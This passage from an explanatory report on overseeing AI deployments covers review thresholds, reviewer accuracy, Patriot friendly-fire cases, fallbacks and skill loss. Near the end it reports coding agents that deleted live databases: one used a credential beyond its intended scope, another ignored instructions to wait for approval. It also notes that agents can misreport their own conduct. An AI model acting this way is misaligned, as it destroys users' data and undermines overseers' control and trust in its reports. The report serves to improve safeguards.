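3. The testers set half of the cases aside. On the other half they try out different confidence thresholds. The organisation would accept any verdict at or above the threshold and send the rest to a reviewer.
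4. They pick the threshold that sends the fewest cases to review while reaching the target plus a margin of 5 points.
5. They apply that threshold, unchanged, to the cases they set aside. The policy qualifies only if the 95 percent lower bound on its reliability reaches the target.

The combined reliability of the agent and reviewer is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*, where *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those, and *h* is the reviewer's accuracy on the rest. For an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5, *c* was 70.4 percent and *a* was 83.7 percent. With *h* at 90 percent, reliability is 85.6 percent. The lower bound was 82.6 percent, so the policy qualified.

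The last step keeps the testers from accepting a threshold that did well by luck. An agent based on GLM-5.2 needed review for only 10.9 percent of the cases set aside, and its estimated reliability was 76.2 percent, just above the target. But the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5 percent, below the target, so the agent failed. The margin in the fourth step is also important, because over a range of targets, 95 percent of the policies qualified with it and only 46 percent without it.

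Two agents with nearly the same accuracy needed different amounts of human review. In the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 percent. To qualify at the 76 percent target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its verdicts, compared with 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand audits. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence better separated its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

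The two agents were less closely matched in accuracy on the cases set aside. The breakdown by type of verdict implies that Sonnet 5 was right in 75 percent of them and GPT-5.4 in 69 percent. The testers had already fixed the thresholds, so this gap does not explain the difference in the number of reviews, but it shows how much accuracy can vary between two samples of 375 cases.

The gap also depends on what counts as success. In about 22 percent of all runs, the agent made a serious mistake in how it reached its verdict, whether or not the verdict was right. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, Sonnet 5 needed review for 41.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 for 46.9 percent. They write that neither agent could then be deployed, but according to the paper's results, both still qualified for deployment.

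An organisation can also use the verdict itself to decide which cases a person should review. The researchers tried a policy that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person, however confident the agent was. It needed slightly less review on average (48.9 percent of cases rather than 53.0), although the researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. This was because the agents' indeterminate verdicts were right much less often than their other verdicts. Some agents also give confidence figures that are too crude to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different values, and no confidence threshold met the target, so it qualified only when a person checked every case.

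### The reviewer in the calculation

No one reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90 percent of the cases that reached them, for every agent and every threshold. They say that their results depend on this assumption and that future evaluations should measure reviewers directly. It is still a big assumption for a method of testing people and AI together, because it leaves the reviewers' accuracy untested.

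The cases that reach a reviewer are the ones the agent was unsure about, and the agent was wrong about nearly half of them. One can work out the numbers from the published results for the 375 cases set aside:

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts accepted without review | 264 | 228 |
| Accepted verdicts that were wrong | 43 | 50 |
| Verdicts sent to a reviewer | 111 | 147 |
| Reviewed verdicts that were wrong | 50 | 65 |
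| Errors the reviewer must correct to be right 90 percent of the time | about 39 | about 50 |
| Errors the reviewer must correct for the policy to qualify | about 14 | about 36 |

The last two rows assume that the reviewer never changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. To judge 90 percent of the cases from Sonnet 5 correctly, she has to correct 39 of its 50 errors. If she approved whatever the agent had written, she would be correct on 55 percent of them. The nursing students at Ohio State followed misleading predictions even though the contrary evidence was on the same screen, which is a reason to doubt that 90 percent is a safe guess.

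READY offers some protection against a wrong guess about reviewer accuracy, because it calculates the lowest accuracy at which each policy would still qualify. This is 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4, which means a reviewer has to correct more than a quarter of Sonnet 5's mistakes but more than half of GPT-5.4's. For a manager who is unsure of her reviewers, that difference probably matters more than the 96 extra reviews.

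If reviewers are right only 80 percent of the time, the average share of cases that need review rises from 53 to 76 percent. At the 76 percent target, nine of the 16 agents would then need a person to check every case, so using them would save no reviewing. The assumed reviewer accuracy also limits the targets an organisation can consider. When the target was 85 percent, every agent needed review for more than 90 percent of cases, because the 5-point margin means the policy has to reach 90 percent, which is the most the assumed reviewer can deliver.

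A fixed accuracy also leaves out the effect of workload. A reviewer who gets 392 cases in every thousand may check each one less carefully than a reviewer who gets 296. Similarly, READY's cost estimate in this example assigns every review the same cost, although doubtful cases probably take longer.

Under either policy, nobody checks the verdicts the agent was confident about, and 43 of Sonnet 5's confident verdicts were wrong. READY weights these errors equally unless the organisation sets a separate limit on severe ones. A hospital would be wise to set such a limit. It would also be wise to have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts, because otherwise it would not notice if the agent became confidently wrong more often.

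The method also takes little work, partly because the person comes in only after the agent has finished, so testers can run each agent once and then try any number of thresholds on the saved results. If a person approves or corrects individual steps while an agent is working, each intervention changes what the agent does next, and the testers have to run every policy separately. Chatrath and colleagues have not yet tested this step-by-step oversight, although people would have to use it with an agent that sends messages or changes records as it works.

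For audits, measuring the reviewers would be fairly simple. The hospital could give its own clinicians the 111 cases that Sonnet 5 was unsure about, show them the agent's verdict and confidence as they would appear in normal work, and ask them to decide at their usual pace. One version of READY's formula already uses the reviewers' actual results instead of the assumed 90 percent.

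## Preparing people and system to coordinate

A joint test shows how well people and a system work together, but a poor result does not show what to change. Staff may not be able to tell what the system is doing, or they may see it making a mistake and have no way to stop it. An organisation can check for each of these problems separately before it fields the system.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people who work together need to agree to do so, predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground (shared knowledge and assumptions). Their ten challenges apply these requirements to machines.

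Klein and colleagues wrote the challenges to guide research, so they do not specify what would count as meeting them. A tester has to supply that. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to rearrange the day's operations when surgeons run late, working alongside a human coordinator. In a simulator, the challenges could become these checks:

| What the agent must do | It passes if |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep to an agreement to work together, and give notice when it can't | Testers cut off its staffing data, and it alerts the coordinator before changing anything else |
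| 2. Keep track of what its teammates are doing | She starts moving an operation by hand, and it leaves that operation alone |
| 3. Be predictable | Testers pause the simulation 20 times to ask her what it will do next, and she is right at least 18 times |
| 4. Accept direction | She tells it to stop or change course, and it does so within five seconds every time |
| 5. Show its status and intentions | A coordinator starting her shift can work out from the screen, within a minute, what it is doing and what it will do next |
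| 6. Interpret people's signals | She notes that a surgeon is unwell, and it stops assigning him operations or asks what she wants |
| 7. Negotiate goals | An emergency makes it impossible to finish on time, and it leaves her to choose what to postpone |
| 8. Plan collaboratively | She changes half of its plan, and it replans around her changes |
| 9. Help manage attention | It warns her of trouble while she can still act, and she notices the warning among its other messages |
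| 10. Keep down the cost of coordinating | The job takes less of her time with the agent than without it |

The hospital would choose the numbers to suit the stakes. For example, if the agent stops on command in all 20 trials, it could still fail to stop up to 14 percent of the time, so that check needs hundreds of trials.

The ninth check matters most when a system is near its limits. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing with no indication to the crew. When it can no longer compensate, the crew may take over too late or unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but they warn that it tends to go off too early or too late. The tester should therefore make the trouble build up gradually and record how much time the coordinator has left when she notices it.

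In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make with each other. Agents built on language models can now discuss a plan in ordinary sentences, so they are probably much better at interpreting signals and negotiating goals. But an agent may wrongly describe what it is about to do, so testers should compare its description with what it then does. Klein and colleagues also noted that making agents more adaptable can make them less predictable, so an agent that adjusts to each coordinator may do worse on the third check.

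The list barely covers who holds authority at each moment. To check this, the tester can pause the simulation and ask everyone separately who may approve or stop the agent's next action, and what will happen if nobody does anything. They should all give the same answers. In 2003, the US Army shot down a friendly aircraft, partly because soldiers in one of its air-defence battalions probably lacked a shared understanding of these points.

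### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews did use it in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for people to control each step. After the war, the Army had great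 confidence in the automatic mode. Hawley warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper, but his warning had no effect.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules for self-defence and fired. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

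Commanders then wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

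American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in that campaign, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, stopping eight and probably the ninth, and none did any damage. Both can be true because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly flights and so few enemy missiles, even a tiny chance of misidentifying each flight could make a large share of the shots wrong.

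### Faults in the system, the training and the command

The system's most direct fault was in how it classified targets. The British inquiry found that the system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's equipment for answering identification queries had also failed, probably because it lost power, and the cockpit may not have shown the failure.

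Both weaknesses had shown up earlier in tests or exercises. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that Patriot had misclassified targets in a series of operational tests. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and nobody put the test results into the operators' training or procedures, so the Army fielded Patriot as if the tests had gone well. The Defense Science Board adds that the military's system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many exercises.

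The crews' training made things worse. Hawley quotes the Army's classified inquiry, which criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot units had a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The British inquiry found that the training of the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that operators had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

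In the Tornado case, the command arrangements left the Patriot crew isolated. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a nearby battery's radio. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and they had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted way of identifying friendly aircraft. The planners who set the Tornado's route home had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. In the F/A-18 case, the effect of the order to make the launchers ready depended on the batteries' mode, which the tactical director either did not know or had forgotten.

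US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to the aircraft's failed equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shot, but narrower criteria or a more patient crew probably would have too, and repairing the Tornado's equipment would not have protected the F/A-18. The British inquiry is more useful because it lists eight contributory factors, each of which someone could address.

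Hawley is not neutral, since he had predicted trouble and studies how people work with automation. But the Defense Science Board's panel, whose members came largely from defence companies and laboratories, also found Patriot's operating method too automatic and its operators too ready to trust the software.

### What a human in the loop needs

The Board's remedy was to give operators more control. Many organisations similarly promise to keep a "human in the loop" when they use AI. The F/A-18 case shows that this can provide little protection, because commanders had just added a human decision to the process, and that decision set off the launch.

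The National Academies committee cites a NATO working group that identified five conditions for meaningful human control. Here is how the two Patriot decisions compare with them:

| What the person needs | The Tornado decision | The F/A-18 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | Yes, though the crew's training discouraged doubt | Yes |
| The ability to change what the system does | Yes, by not firing | Yes, by leaving the launchers on standby |
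| Time to act | About a minute | Little, with a missile apparently on its way |
| Enough understanding of the situation | No, because the crew lacked the wider picture | No, because the track was false |
| The ability to predict the system | Apparently not, because waiting would probably have changed the classification | No, because the director did not expect a launch |

In both cases people had the authority to prevent the shot but lacked the information to use that authority well. After the second loss, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Its controllers may have had better information, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. The order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles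 to stop.

Authority should therefore go to someone who has both the information and the time. If nobody has both, the organisation can restrict the system to situations where somebody does, or let the system act alone and demand the evidence needed to justify doing so. Hawley accepts that a highly automated defence is necessary against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who tried to control each shot.

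The organisation should calculate whether its reviewers have enough time to check cases during its busiest hour. A reviewer who needs three minutes to check a case properly can check 20 an hour. If the system sends her 60 an hour, she needs two more reviewers to help her, or she will approve 40 of them without a proper check.

A reviewer who has enough time may still stop paying attention. Writing in C4ISRNET, Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with a poorly explained error message, and operators had to press a key to continue. Some pressed it dozens or hundreds of times a day, so they also pressed it when the machine was malfunctioning. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. Dickerson says that in military settings the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. This seems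 too strong, because a bored reviewer still catches some errors, but he is right about organisations that use the reviewer as a reason not to fix the machine. Hawley goes further than most critics and says that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

A reviewer's freedom to choose also depends on how her superiors treat mistakes. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that a commander who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. Superiors who want people to override the system when it is wrong must tolerate some reasonable overrides that turn out badly.

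An organisation may also blame the person in the loop for failures that began elsewhere. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not terminated the F/A-18 engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Teaching people how a system behaves

Hawley recommends practical training with difficult cases, long enough for crews to learn when they can rely on the system and when they need to look more closely. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but by 2017 it had not made the training much longer. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

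In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) also recommend teaching operators about their own habits. They point out that drivers with anti-lock brakes were found to drive faster and closer to the car in front, and argue that people who know about this tendency are better at correcting it.

Most of this advice comes from experience with other technologies, but *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) directly compared ways of introducing people to an AI teammate. Sixty students and faculty members played a surveillance game in which a person and an AI agent each flew an aircraft and identified targets and their weapons. Identifying weapons was dangerous, but the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage. Before the main game, one group read a six-page description of how the agent worked, including its strengths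 and weaknesses, a second played a practice round with the agent, and a third learned only the commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

Average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the third group. On a three-question quiz about what the agent would do, the first two groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the third 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

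The preparation changed how people played, particularly in the first two rounds. Both prepared groups were quicker to give the agent the dangerous work. The readers delegated the most, often leaving all the weapons to the agent. This was safe, but it kept many of them from the highest scores because the agent could not find every weapon in time by itself. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use the document. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, and they understood less about the reasons for its actions. They also reported more effort and frustration.

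Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured practice and free exploration. This is sensible, because documentation and practice had different strengths, but the study did not test the combination or give free exploration its own group. The practice group could try out commands without risk, so its training included some free exploration as well as structured practice. The study also had only about 20 people per group, all with video game experience, and the agent followed fixed rules. It therefore can't show which method best prepares people for a system that is sometimes badly wrong, which is the preparation the Patriot crews needed.

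One minor result suggests that technical staff should not be excused from training. In the two prepared groups, people with experience of AI did worse on the quiz than people without it (1.45 against 2.11). Bowers and colleagues call the trend weak but suggest that the experienced people assumed this agent worked like others they knew.

### When an update breaks what users have learned

Anything people learn about a system may stop being true when its developer updates it. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make a system more accurate but its team less accurate, because users keep trusting the system in cases where only the old version was reliable. They call an update compatible if the new version is still right in every case where the old one was.

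In an invented example, a system reads 100 invoices a day for a clerk. The old version gets all 80 typed invoices right and all 20 handwritten ones wrong. The clerk knows this, so she accepts its readings of the typed invoices and reads the handwritten ones herself. She gets 18 of those right, so together they get 98 right.

The new version reads every handwritten invoice correctly but gets 15 typed ones wrong, all in foreign currencies. Accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent. If the clerk carries on as before, the team gets 65 typed and 18 handwritten invoices right, a total of 83. The new version is right on only 65 of the 80 invoices the old one got right, so its compatibility is 81 percent.

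Once she learns the new pattern, she can read the foreign invoices herself. If she is as accurate on those, the team will average 98.5. The update therefore causes 15 extra errors for each day she takes to adjust, and prevents half an error a day afterwards. If she adjusts in one day, the team needs another 30 days to make up the loss, so it will never catch up if a new model with different weaknesses arrives every few weeks.

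A compatible update could avoid this. If the new version had reached 85 percent by getting five of the handwritten invoices right and making no new mistakes, the team would still have got 98 right on the first day. The example exaggerates the problem because the old version's errors were perfectly predictable. If the clerk had never known where the old version went wrong, she would have had no useful habits for the update to disrupt.

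The Pentagon's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release puts its staff in the clerk's position, unless somebody checks what has changed. A tester can run both versions on the same cases and list those only the old version gets right. If those cases share a pattern, she can warn users of it before the switch. If they don't, users cannot easily adjust, and it may be better to keep the old version for that job until a more compatible one is available. Either way, she should repeat the prediction check with the people who will use the new version.

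Making a new system feel like the old one can also be dangerous. Christianson and colleagues describe how Boeing moved the engines on its 737 Max, which changed how the aircraft flew. Boeing then added software to make it handle like the older 737, so pilots would not need extensive retraining. When a sensor supplied false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed. The software was compatible with what pilots had learned in normal flight, but it behaved in a new way when a sensor failed. Testers should therefore compare the old and new versions with faulty inputs as well as good ones.

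## Preparing a fallback for when the system fails

Even a team that works well with an AI system needs a fallback, which is a staffed and practised way to continue the work when the system fails or somebody switches it off. A fallback can easily exist only on paper. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper about British financial firms, calls a fallback "fictional" unless the organisation keeps people in post to do the work, those people can still do it without the AI, and they practise often enough. Shelby's examples are invented firms, so they can't show how common fictional fallbacks are, but an organisation can apply the same three tests to its own fallback.

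Suppose an insurer has an AI system that decides 400 claims a day.

### Noticing the failure

If the system stops, claims stop moving and somebody notices within the hour. A failure is harder to notice when the system keeps returning answers on time and in the right format, but more of them are wrong. Shelby gives the example of a lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application promptly, but its scores for the new customers become less and less accurate. Software that monitors whether the service is running reports no problem.

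Staff who read the output may follow it anyway, as the nursing students at Ohio State did. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites another experiment, in which inexperienced mammogram readers fell from 79.7 percent correct to 19.8 percent when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

So the insurer has to look for plausible errors deliberately. It could have someone decide 20 randomly chosen claims a day without seeing the system's answers, then compare the two sets of decisions. In a five-day week the checker would decide 100 claims, and the insurer would investigate if the system got six or more of them wrong. If the system's usual error rate is 2 percent, this would happen by chance in about 1.6 percent of weeks. If the rate rises to 6 percent, it would happen in 56 percent of weeks, so the insurer would take 1.8 weeks on average to notice. By then the system would have made about 140 more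 errors than at the old rate. An insurer that can't tolerate that many needs to pay for more checks, which would shorten the delay.

The insurer can also test the people who review the system's output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026) suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about three in ten real errors of the same kind. The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and the insurer must remove them before they reach a customer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could later use to judge performance.

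### Who takes over, and how much they can do

The insurer has two trained people who can each decide 60 claims a day by hand. Together they can do 120, so every day without the system adds 280 claims to the backlog. After five days the backlog is 1,400. If the system then comes back and handles all the new claims, the two people need nearly 12 working days to clear the backlog.

Keeping up without the system would take seven people, and few insurers would pay five more people to wait for a failure. It is cheaper to decide beforehand which claims are urgent. If 100 of the 400 daily claims are urgent, two people can handle those and 20 others. The insurer should also decide how large a backlog it can accept. The backlog would grow by 280 claims a day, so with a limit of 840 the fallback would last three days. After that, the insurer would need outside help or have to stop taking some kinds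 of claim. British financial regulators require firms to set a similar limit, called an impact tolerance, for their important services.

These figures assume that both people are at work. If one is on holiday, 40 urgent claims go undecided each day and the total backlog reaches 840 in two and a half days. The insurer should plan for the worst day it can ordinarily expect and train at least a third person. Someone on every shift also needs the authority to switch the system off without asking permission and working access to whatever people used before it.

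Fallback capacity tends to shrink when the system works well. In one of Shelby's invented firms, an AI assistant answers customers' questions and a contact centre can take over from it. Managers may see the contact centre idle and cut its staff until it can no longer cope.

The fallback can be at least partly automated. Shelby describes another firm that replaces fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm keeps the old rules up to date, it can return to them, but if it has discarded them, it may have nothing to return to. A second AI model can also serve as a fallback, but it won't help during an outage at the supplier if both models come from that supplier.

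### How long a person needs

Takeover time is the time between a system's failure, or its request for help, and a person doing the work properly. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured part of it in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, using 26 drivers in a simulated automated car on a motorway at 70 miles per hour. The car prompted them to take back control in situations that were not urgent. They took a median of about 4.5 seconds when they had been watching the system. When they had been reading a magazine, they took about 6 seconds, and the slowest drivers took more than 20.

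At that speed a car travels about 190 metres in 6 seconds and more than 600 metres in 20. Allowing only the median time leaves half of the drivers too little, so the slowest drivers matter more than the typical one. People may react faster in an emergency, but a driver who has grabbed the wheel may not understand the traffic yet.

The system also needs something safe to do while it waits. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions that a Waymo taxi that meets an ambiguous road calls a remote specialist for guidance. If the car can wait safely, the specialist doesn't have to take over within seconds. At the insurer, the system could stop taking new claims, hold any unsent payments, and give staff a list of what it has and hasn't finished. Without the list, staff may pay some claims twice.

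Stopping isn't always safe, however. If a bank's payment monitor fails, the bank can let every payment through unchecked, which helps criminals, or block them all, which stops people from paying their rent. Somebody should make that choice before the failure, because there will be little time to discuss it afterwards.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

An agent can do serious damage before anyone can take over. In April 2026 this happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and backups with a single command to Railway, its cloud provider.

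According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the problem began with an error in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent then found a token, a stored credential that works like a password, and used it to reach the live system. Crane said the company had created the token for changing internet domains, but it could also delete live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the original data.

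Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account on Railway's blog largely agrees with this. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. It also recovered the data, by 27 April according to Tom's Hardware. In the meantime, PocketOS had begun rebuilding what it could by hand.

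Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. The facts about access are more useful, since they show which safeguards would have helped:

| Safeguard | What it would have changed | What would still have gone wrong |
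|---|---|---|
| A token that could change only domains | Railway would have refused the deletion | The original error in staging |
| A 48-hour delay on all deletions | PocketOS could have restored everything once it noticed | An interruption until then |
| Backups kept somewhere else | PocketOS could have restored the last backup | The loss of anything newer than that backup |
| A person's approval for every deletion | Somebody could have refused | A tired approver might have agreed |

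The narrow token would have prevented the most damage, because it would have worked even if nobody was watching. Telling the agent what not to do is no substitute. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

An agent with narrow permissions can still make mistakes in the work it is allowed to do, such as editing customers' records wrongly, so the organisation must also be able to undo its actions. They must stay reversible for longer than it takes to notice the problem. Forty-eight hours is plenty when an entire database disappears, but far too short if the insurer's system has been making subtle mistakes for ten days and has handled 4,000 claims. Restoring a ten-day-old copy of the database would also erase the correct decisions made since,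 so the insurer needs a log that lets it find and reverse individual changes.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential email or paying a fraudster who then vanishes. The insurer can delay such actions or require approval for them. It should keep the list of actions that need approval short, so that approvers still read each request.

### Whether people keep their skill

The insurer's two people can decide 60 claims a day only if they keep the skill to do it. The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to point out suspected growths. According to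 *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the research on AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

A fall of six percentage points would mean missed growths, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The study covered short periods in one country. Bauer adds that other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the fall, and that the journal has published a correction to the analysis.

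*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors after the researchers removed their AI. The trial measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres before, during and after AI use, which is a less established measure than the adenoma rate. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

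This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall to roughly 23 percent after the AI was gone, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did the unaided colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. If so, people would perform worst in the first days after a system fails, when an organisation relies on its fallback most.

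### How much work keeps a skill alive

Singh and colleagues offer a formula for how much work people must do to stay in practice. It comes from a theoretical model, not from measurements. The model concerns a worker who is less good at the task than the AI is when it works. *h* is the share of the work that goes through the worker, either because she does it herself or because she reviews it closely. She forgets at a rate *γ* on the share left to the AI, and learns at a rate *φ* on her own share, but only to the extent that the AI fails, which it does with probability *π*. Her skill stays level when *γ*(1 − *h*) = *φπh*, which gives

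*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.05 and *φ* = 1, she must handle 50 percent of the work if the AI fails 5 percent of the time, and 91 percent if it fails 0.5 percent of the time. A more reliable AI therefore requires more human work, because she learns from its failures and they are rarer. The insurer would have to decide 200 claims a day by hand in the first case and 364 in the second, but its two people can decide only 120.

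These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. Bauer relaxes it by letting a correct output teach some fraction *κ* of what a failure does. The formula becomes *h* = *γ*/(*φ*(*κ* + *π*(1 − *κ*)) + *γ*), and with the same *γ* and *φ* it gives:

| What checking a correct output teaches, compared with a failure | Share needed if the AI fails 5 percent of the time | Share needed if it fails 0.5 percent of the time |
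|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 percent | 91 percent |
| A tenth as much | 26 percent | 32 percent |
| Half as much | 9 percent | 9 percent |

If people learn even a little from ordinary cases, the requirement falls sharply, and if they learn half as much, reliability has almost no effect. Bauer thinks the true fraction is probably low, because people who check an AI's suggestion often defer to it, but nobody has measured it. Someone who decides a claim before seeing the AI's answer probably learns more than someone who only approves that answer, so how people do their share may matter as much as how large it is.

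In Singh and colleagues' model, people notice the AI's failures because the worker takes over whenever it is down. Workers learn nothing from a plausible error that nobody catches. Keeping workers at their current skill level isn't always worthwhile. In the model, an employer whose workers can't leave aims only for enough skill to take over, and lets people above that level get somewhat worse.

### How often to rehearse

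Working without the AI from time to time may preserve much of people's skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a simulation in which human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, settled at 0.127 when a highly capable AI was always available and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Under other assumptions the improvement ranged from 1.2-fold to 11-fold, so the simulation supports regular practice without the AI but doesn't establish how much is needed.

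The insurer couldn't switch its system off one day in four, because each of those days would add 280 claims to the backlog. Instead, each of the two people could decide ten claims a day without seeing the system's answers. The insurer needs the same 20 claims a day to detect plausible errors, so one routine would serve both purposes. But it covers only 5 percent of the work, less than the formula requires in any row of the table, so the insurer shouldn't assume that it is enough.

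The insurer could settle the matter with a rehearsal, switching the system off for half a day without warning the two people and recording how soon somebody notices, how long they take to decide the first claim, how many they decide in an hour and how many they get wrong. The outage would leave a backlog of about 140 claims, which they could clear in a little over a day once the system was back. In another rehearsal, the insurer could leave the system running but plant errors in its output, to find out whether anyone is willing to switch off a system that appears to be working.

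The insurer should also practise restoring its data on a separate machine, as if the live storage and everything kept with it were gone. With this test, PocketOS would have discovered in an afternoon that its backups would not survive the loss of its live storage.

There is no good evidence for any particular interval between rehearsals, so the insurer should set it based on how well people do in them. It might start with monthly rehearsals and move to one every three months if both people can still decide 60 claims a day at their usual accuracy. If they have slowed to 45 each, their combined 90 won't cover the 100 urgent claims, so the insurer should return to monthly rehearsals or give them more claims to decide unaided. It should also hold an extra rehearsal when a trained person leaves or the workload grows. At 600 claims a day, the same two people would fall behind by 480 a day and reach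 the backlog limit of 840 during the second day.

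## Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

An organisation with a working fallback can afford to learn some things in use. It can limit the harm by releasing the system in stages, widening its users, tasks or authority only when the evidence from the last stage supports it. The hospital that sorts 10,000 referrals a year could use these four:

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence that opens the stage | What the stage cannot show |
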